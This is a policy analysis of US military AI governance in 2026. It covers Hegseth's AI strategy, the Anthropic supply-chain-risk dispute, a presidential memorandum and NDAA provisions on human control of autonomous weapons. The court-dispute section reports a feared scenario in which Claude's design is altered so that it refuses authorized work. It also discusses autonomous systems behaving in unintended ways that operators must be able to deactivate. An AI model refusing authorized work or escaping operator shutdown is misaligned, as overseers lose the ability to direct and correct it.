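On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders an AI strategy for what the administration now calls the Department of War. The Department of War (2026) gave its new view of responsible AI under the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth ruled out AI models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful. He also wanted models free from usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications". He gave three orders to put this into effect:

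- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer had 90 days to set benchmarks for the objectivity of models, as a main criterion for buying them.
- The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.
- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer had to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy.

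Hegseth neither revoked nor mentioned the 2020 principles in the public text. He cited a May 2021 department memorandum on data catalogs, but not the one on responsible AI that Hicks signed that month. In practice, though, his order to align existing guidance with the strategy means that the strategy prevails over the principles if they conflict. The Arms Control Association similarly took the strategy to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

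Defense One (2026) went further and counted responsible AI and ethics among the "blockers" that Hegseth wanted to eliminate. This slightly overstates his list, which covers data sharing, security authorizations, contracting, hiring, "test and evaluation and certification", and other policies that slow fielding, but does not name ethics. The practical difference may be small, though, because the "reliable" principle consists of testing. Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them.

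The Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may matter more than the rhetoric because it can "waive non-statutory requirements". The principles are non-statutory, so on a plain reading the Board could excuse a project from them without the secretary withdrawing them. It could not waive section 1544, which is a statute.

The danger to the "equitable" principle is more indirect. The strategy does not forbid the steps against bias that the principle requires, but a program manager who corrects a model's bias against some group of officers might reasonably wonder whether someone will call the correction ideological tuning. Toh argued that a related executive order of July 2025 could lead companies to cut back on bias testing for much the same reason.

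### The dispute with Anthropic

The department's push for "any lawful use" terms soon brought it into conflict with Anthropic, whose Claude models it had used in military operations since 2024. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. On February 24 Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". The company refused on February 26.

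The government's response went far beyond ending a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

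Anthropic had demanded assurances that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government rejected any restrictions, citing national security, according to Metz in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Yet NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for those purposes. The Pentagon's supporters object mainly to a supplier having the final word. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, pointed to the uncertainty created when the vendor of a mission-critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Anthropic told the courts that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing, and that this threatened every contractor whose views officials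 dislike.

Two courts have reached opposite results on different designations of Anthropic. On August 27 a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, and called the record behind the government's actions "slim". On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing authorized work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). That decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems.

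Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The request was apparently still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

The 2020 principles played no visible part in the dispute, which was about contract terms, procurement law and the Constitution. They could hardly have helped Anthropic, because they are instructions to department personnel and give a supplier no rights. The phrase "any lawful use" also makes legality the only test, so the department could use a model in a way that broke the principles and still comply with its contract, as long as the use was lawful.

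Judges are also unlikely to intervene on their own. When the appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation, it contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the passage.

Unlike the principles, Anthropic's terms set a limit that someone outside the department could enforce. But the Pentagon has a point that it is odd for a company to set limits on an elected government's military. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that this authority belongs with Congress.

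### The June memorandum and the missing directive

Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 covers AI across the national security agencies and appears to take account of the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, which they report to two White House advisers.

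On responsible AI, the memorandum is closer to the 2020 principles than Hegseth's strategy is, although Trump does not name them either:

| 2020 principle | Hegseth's strategy, January 2026 | Trump's memorandum, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | One accountable leader for each priority project | Commanders and agency heads stay accountable for respecting civil liberties and the law |
| Equitable | No ideological "tuning"; benchmarks for objectivity | No embedded "ideological bias" |
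| Traceable | Data catalogs, to give AI developers access | Training on what AI can and cannot do; no duty to keep auditable records |
| Reliable | Testing and certification listed among possible "blockers" | AI must be reliable and robust, with rigorous testing |
| Governable | No requirement for an off switch | People must be able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed" |

But enforcement is no stronger. Small Wars Journal noted that the memorandum promises "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would carry it out. The memorandum also ends with a standard clause that gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

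Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. The new version must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the memorandum's policies, which include removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Trump did not say whether the senior reviews or the standard of human judgment should stay. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked what the department would do to limit the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force.

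The deadline passed on September 3. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so it is unclear what Hegseth has changed, if anything. He may have missed the deadline, or he may have signed a new directive without releasing it. In that case, the law would entitle the defense committees to a notice within 30 days explaining the change and the reasons for it, but it would not require any public disclosure.

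Unless that has happened, the 2023 version, which includes the text of the five principles, still applies. If the rewrite leaves that text out, officials reviewing a new weapon will no longer have a directive to apply the principles.

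## What would the committee's 2027 defense bill put into law?

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027, S. 4784, would write rules on human control of autonomous weapons and targeting software into permanent law, so a new version of Directive 3000.09 could not remove them. The bill's two main sections on the subject do not mention the 2020 principles and cover much less of the department's AI than the principles do.

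The committee finished its markup on June 10, 2026. Section 1647 would set rules for designing, reviewing and testing these systems. Section 1653 would give the secretary of defense 180 days to issue regulations on human responsibility for the use of force. As printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), Section 1647 begins by making it department policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, and neither section opposes military AI. The bill would also permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary.

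### The principles without their name

Section 1647 gives the secretary five duties. These duties follow the order of the Pentagon's five principles and reuse some of their phrases, so the drafters almost certainly worked from the principles.

| 2020 principle | Duty in section 1647 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel use "appropriate levels of human judgment" and stay responsible for development, deployment and use | Adds a duty to monitor AI-enabled autonomous weapons |
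| Equitable | "Deliberate steps to ensure accuracy" | Drops bias |
| Traceable | An "appropriate understanding" of the technology | Drops the general duty to keep methods and data open to audit |
| Reliable | Routine testing for safety, security and effectiveness throughout a system's life | Drops "explicit, well-defined uses" |
| Governable | Operators can disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system | Specifies human intervention |

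The bill changes the "equitable" principle the most. A targeting model can be accurate on average and still mistake young men for fighters more often than it does other people. A duty to ensure accuracy might not require anyone to deal with that, as the 2020 principle would. The new wording fits Hegseth's objection to ideological "tuning", so the committee's Republicans may have found it easier to accept.

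Section 1647 spells out its duties, so they would still apply even if the department changed or dropped the principles or the directive. Section 1653, however, requires weapons to be consistent with Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", so part of what it requires would change whenever the department changed the directive.

### What counts as human control

Section 1647 sorts weapons into Level 1, if a failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and Level 2, if the risk would be moderate or high. These levels rank how dangerous a weapon is but don't specify how much judgment a person must exercise over it, so the section still does not quite define "appropriate levels of human judgment." The levels mainly affect testing, since Level 2 systems must meet every testing requirement and Level 1 systems only the relevant ones.

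The bill's other standard, "ultimate human responsibility", has more content. A commander or operator must be able to understand the situation in which a weapon operates, supervise it, stop it from using force, and ensure that it complies with the law. To make this possible, each system must do the following "to the maximum extent practicable":

- let operators supervise it during a mission;
- let commanders or operators intervene, or end the use of force, at any stage;
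- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control if it is faulty, jammed, spoofed or under attack;
- give operators enough information about its status and decision logic to control it;
- keep records of targeting data, decision logic and operators' actions;
- comply with US and international law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

The first three apply only "when appropriate given system design". A contractor could abuse that phrase by designing a weapon that nobody can stop and then arguing that stopping it is not appropriate given the design.

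Operators would also have to practice identifying and engaging targets manually, in case the AI fails, and could report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal. But the bill does not say how much time they need to review the AI's recommendations. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) questions whether people who must approve hundreds of AI recommendations under time pressure can exercise independent judgment. It cites a court filing in which the Pentagon's AI chief described how the military used the AI-assisted Maven targeting system during the war with Iran to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". That averages about one target every three minutes, although many people presumably worked in parallel. Sections 1647 and 1653 would not limit the pace.

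### Reviews, tests and records

Like the directive, section 1647 requires a review before development and another before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering, or someone else the secretary designates, would conduct both in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At the first review, the reviewer must verify that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target, and that the system has a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, the developers must have shown that commanders and operators can use the system properly, and must have a way to monitor it for changes that could make it fail.

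Each approval would last three years. Weapons that officials approved or exempted under the directive would need a new review unless they already had a valid approval under the bill. But a "substantially similar variant" of an approved system would not need its own review. This exception could become a large gap for software, because many small updates can add up to a very different product.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The office would also have to test for unexpected behavior and check that engineers can correct it quickly. This would add to the work of an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

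The bill would also create a central repository of incidents, modeled on aviation safety reporting, which covers near misses as well as crashes. If a system selected a target against the commander's intent, the operators would have to report it even if nobody fired. The bill does not specifically require reports of civilian casualties, and the secretary would not have to publish any of the incident reports. Congress would receive a yearly report until 2037 on how the department was carrying out the section.

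Section 1652, a procurement rule, partly makes up for what section 1647 omits from the "traceable" principle. Companies selling the department anything that uses AI would have to supply an inventory of its models, training data and software components, and be able to update that inventory within 48 hours of a request. Unlike section 1647, this rule would cover the model that screens officers for promotion.

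### Exceptions and a wartime clause

Section 1647 has no waiver clause, whereas the directive lets the deputy secretary waive senior review. Most of the section's ten exceptions are sensible, such as those for mines, unguided munitions, and human-supervised defenses against a sudden salvo of missiles. Others are harder to interpret, such as the one for "systems that are not weapon systems". A lawyer might argue that this exempts targeting software, even though a later subsection expressly applies the section to such software.

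The definition of an autonomous weapon could cause more trouble, because it excludes weapons that count as autonomous "solely because" they guide themselves to a class of targets that an operator chose before launch. A missile sent to look for tanks might fall outside the rules even if it picks which tank to hit. A separate exception covers self-guidance only if a person has chosen the individual target, so the drafters may not have intended the broader loophole.

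The bill also provides that nothing in the section may be interpreted to prevent the rapid development and deployment of military AI "in a national security crisis", a conflict or a war. The department could argue that this excuses it from the reviews whenever the country is fighting, as it has been against Iran this year. Unlike a waiver under the directive, this exemption would require no signature or notice to Congress.

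### What the surveillance ban would stop

Unless another statute allows it, the bill would bar the department from using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, to conduct certain monitoring of people in the United States, or to use lethal force through autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. Just Security considers these bans stronger than those in a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, because the committee left out her waiver. The Arms Control Association found the surveillance language less specific than that in other Democratic senators' proposals.

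The bill's text supports the Arms Control Association on surveillance. The ban covers monitoring, tracking, profiling and targeting people in the United States, and some analysis of data about them, but it exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". In effect, it prohibits only surveillance that is already illegal. If the department can lawfully buy Americans' location data and search it with AI, it could keep doing so.

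The ban may not even reach that far, because another subsection limits the requirements of section 1647 to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. A program that sifts location data is usually neither. The department would have a good argument that this limit applies to the ban, though a court might decide that a prohibition is not a "requirement". The bill therefore does little to settle the surveillance half of the Anthropic dispute. The same limit applies to the privacy assessments that section 1647 requires for AI that uses protected personal data.

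### Where the language came from

Most of the language on autonomy and AI comes from a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8, two days before the markup ended. Reed is the committee's senior Democrat. According to the Arms Control Association, the Republican majority accepted the Coons-Reed text into the base version of the defense bill, along with large parts of Senator Mark Kelly's S. 4682, the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act.

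The Coons-Reed bill included the system of sorting AI by level of human judgment. "Ultimate human responsibility" was Kelly's term, and his bill also required the department to keep records of targeting decisions. The committee left out a Coons-Reed exemption for human-supervised weapons that the secretary considers "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, provided Congress does not object. This omission gives the secretary less room to exempt a favored program.

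Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act consists almost entirely of the three bans. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), her office's summary of the bill, also calls for faster adoption of "verified and validated" AI. Her waiver would have let the secretary use autonomous weapons without the usual human judgment in extraordinary circumstances, but only if their error rate was no higher than that of trained people. By dropping the waiver, the committee also lost a measurable standard it could have applied to all such weapons. The standard would have been demanding. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, and only 30% of the time in snow, compared with 84% for human analysts.

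Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also ban AI from targeting nuclear weapons and require uncertain or anomalous outputs to go to a person for further review.

Senator Adam Schiff's S. 4697 comes closest to codifying the 2020 principles. It would require consistency with the principles and the 2022 pathway "as in effect on January 1, 2025", and 30 days' public notice of revisions. Hegseth could still revise department policy, but because of the date, the law would keep requiring the version from before Trump's second term until Congress changed it.

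Fixing the date would leave the principles' terms vague. The pathway is also largely a list of tasks for particular offices, so it will make less sense as those offices finish the tasks or disappear. The committee avoided this problem by copying the duties into the statute. But Schiff's version would keep the principle on bias, at least for the weapons his bill covers, and the public would learn about changes that current law requires the department to explain only to Congress.

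### How "governable" would become checkable

In 2020 the department promised the ability to "disengage or deactivate" AI systems that behave in unintended ways, but it deleted the Defense Innovation Board's words "human or automated". Section 1647 would restore an explicit human role by requiring operators to keep "a means for human intervention" to shut down a system whose behavior is unintended or illegal. It would also make operators responsible for detecting problems, which the 2020 wording treated as an ability of the AI itself.

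Suppose the Army develops an armed drone that patrols an area and attacks vehicles that it classifies as hostile. The "governable" principle alone would require some way to turn the drone off, but would not require anyone outside the program to check. Under the committee's bill, several people would have something specific to examine:

| When | What they could check | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Whether the drone keeps its attacks within a set time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | Under secretary for research and engineering, or the secretary's designee |
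| During testing | Whether trained operators can clearly switch its functions off | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
| Before fielding | Whether the controls and training have been shown to let operators exercise judgment | Under secretary or designee |
| After an attack | Targeting data and the operator's actions | Officials conducting the after-action review |
| After a failure or near miss | Reports that operators lost control | Staff of the incident repository |
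| Every year | The secretary's account of how the department carried out the rules | Congressional defense committees |

The bill calls for a fail-safe that enables manual control when an enemy jams the drone. This would be hard to provide, because manual control usually depends on the radio link that the enemy is jamming. The engineers might program the drone to break off and fly home, which would disengage it without giving anyone control. They would then have to persuade the under secretary that manual control was not "appropriate given system design". The under secretary could be wrong to agree, but at least an identifiable official would have made a decision about a particular weapon.

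Everyone in the table except the members of Congress works for the secretary. Neither section sets a penalty for breaking the rules, and the public would have no right to see the reviews or the incident reports.

### The House bill and the case for discretion

The House bill, H.R. 8800, leaves more decisions to the Pentagon. In an early draft from the House Armed Services Committee, section 1513 calls for an update of the department's policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and section 1501 would set up a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Just Security credits both sections to Representative Sara Jacobs but numbers them 1524 and 1502. The updated policy would have to address human responsibility, intervention, testing, training and auditability, but the department would decide what to require on each.

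ARI complained that the House draft failed to strengthen human oversight. That criticism is fair with respect to binding rules, but the House bill is broader than the Senate's in one way, because it includes AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force. The Senate text covers targeting software that at least helps to confirm a target, so it might not cover software that only suggests possible targets.

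Congress could reasonably leave the details to the department, which can revise a directive as soon as it learns that a rule doesn't work, while Congress usually passes one defense policy act a year. The Senate drafters partly conceded this point when they described section 1647 as "temporary in nature", though they gave it no end date. Their ten exceptions, which include missile defense, also show how many situations a legislator has to foresee.

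The House approach would task a secretary who wants fewer limits with writing them. Zaza Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal that codifying Directive 3000.09 is necessary but insufficient, and that it needs more specifics to make human oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial". A statute seems best suited to specifying who must review a weapon, what records they keep and when Congress hears about it, because these requirements change slowly. The detailed testing rules will probably become outdated sooner, so Congress could more safely leave those to the department.

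### Where the bill stands

The fight over the defense bill has been mostly about the war with Iran. Senate Democrats blocked S. 4784 over the war in mid-July, and on July 23 Senate leaders withdrew the motion to take up the bill. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed H.R. 8800 by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason. House Republicans also planned to attach a bill tightening voter identification rules, which lacked the votes to pass the Senate.

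Talks were moving again by December 3, when Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward a package combining the NDAA with a stopgap funding bill. Current government funding runs out on December 11. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Thune thought the NDAA could pass if it had a bill "to ride on". It was unclear whether Trump and House Republicans would accept a Democratic proposal to block money for offensive operations against Iran.

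No compromise text appeared to be public as of December 3, so the AI provisions that had survived were not yet known. In July, Just Security called it highly likely that at least some of the safeguards would become law. If Congress does not pass the NDAA before the new Congress convenes on January 3, both bills will die, and the armed services committees will have to start again with Democrats in control of the House.
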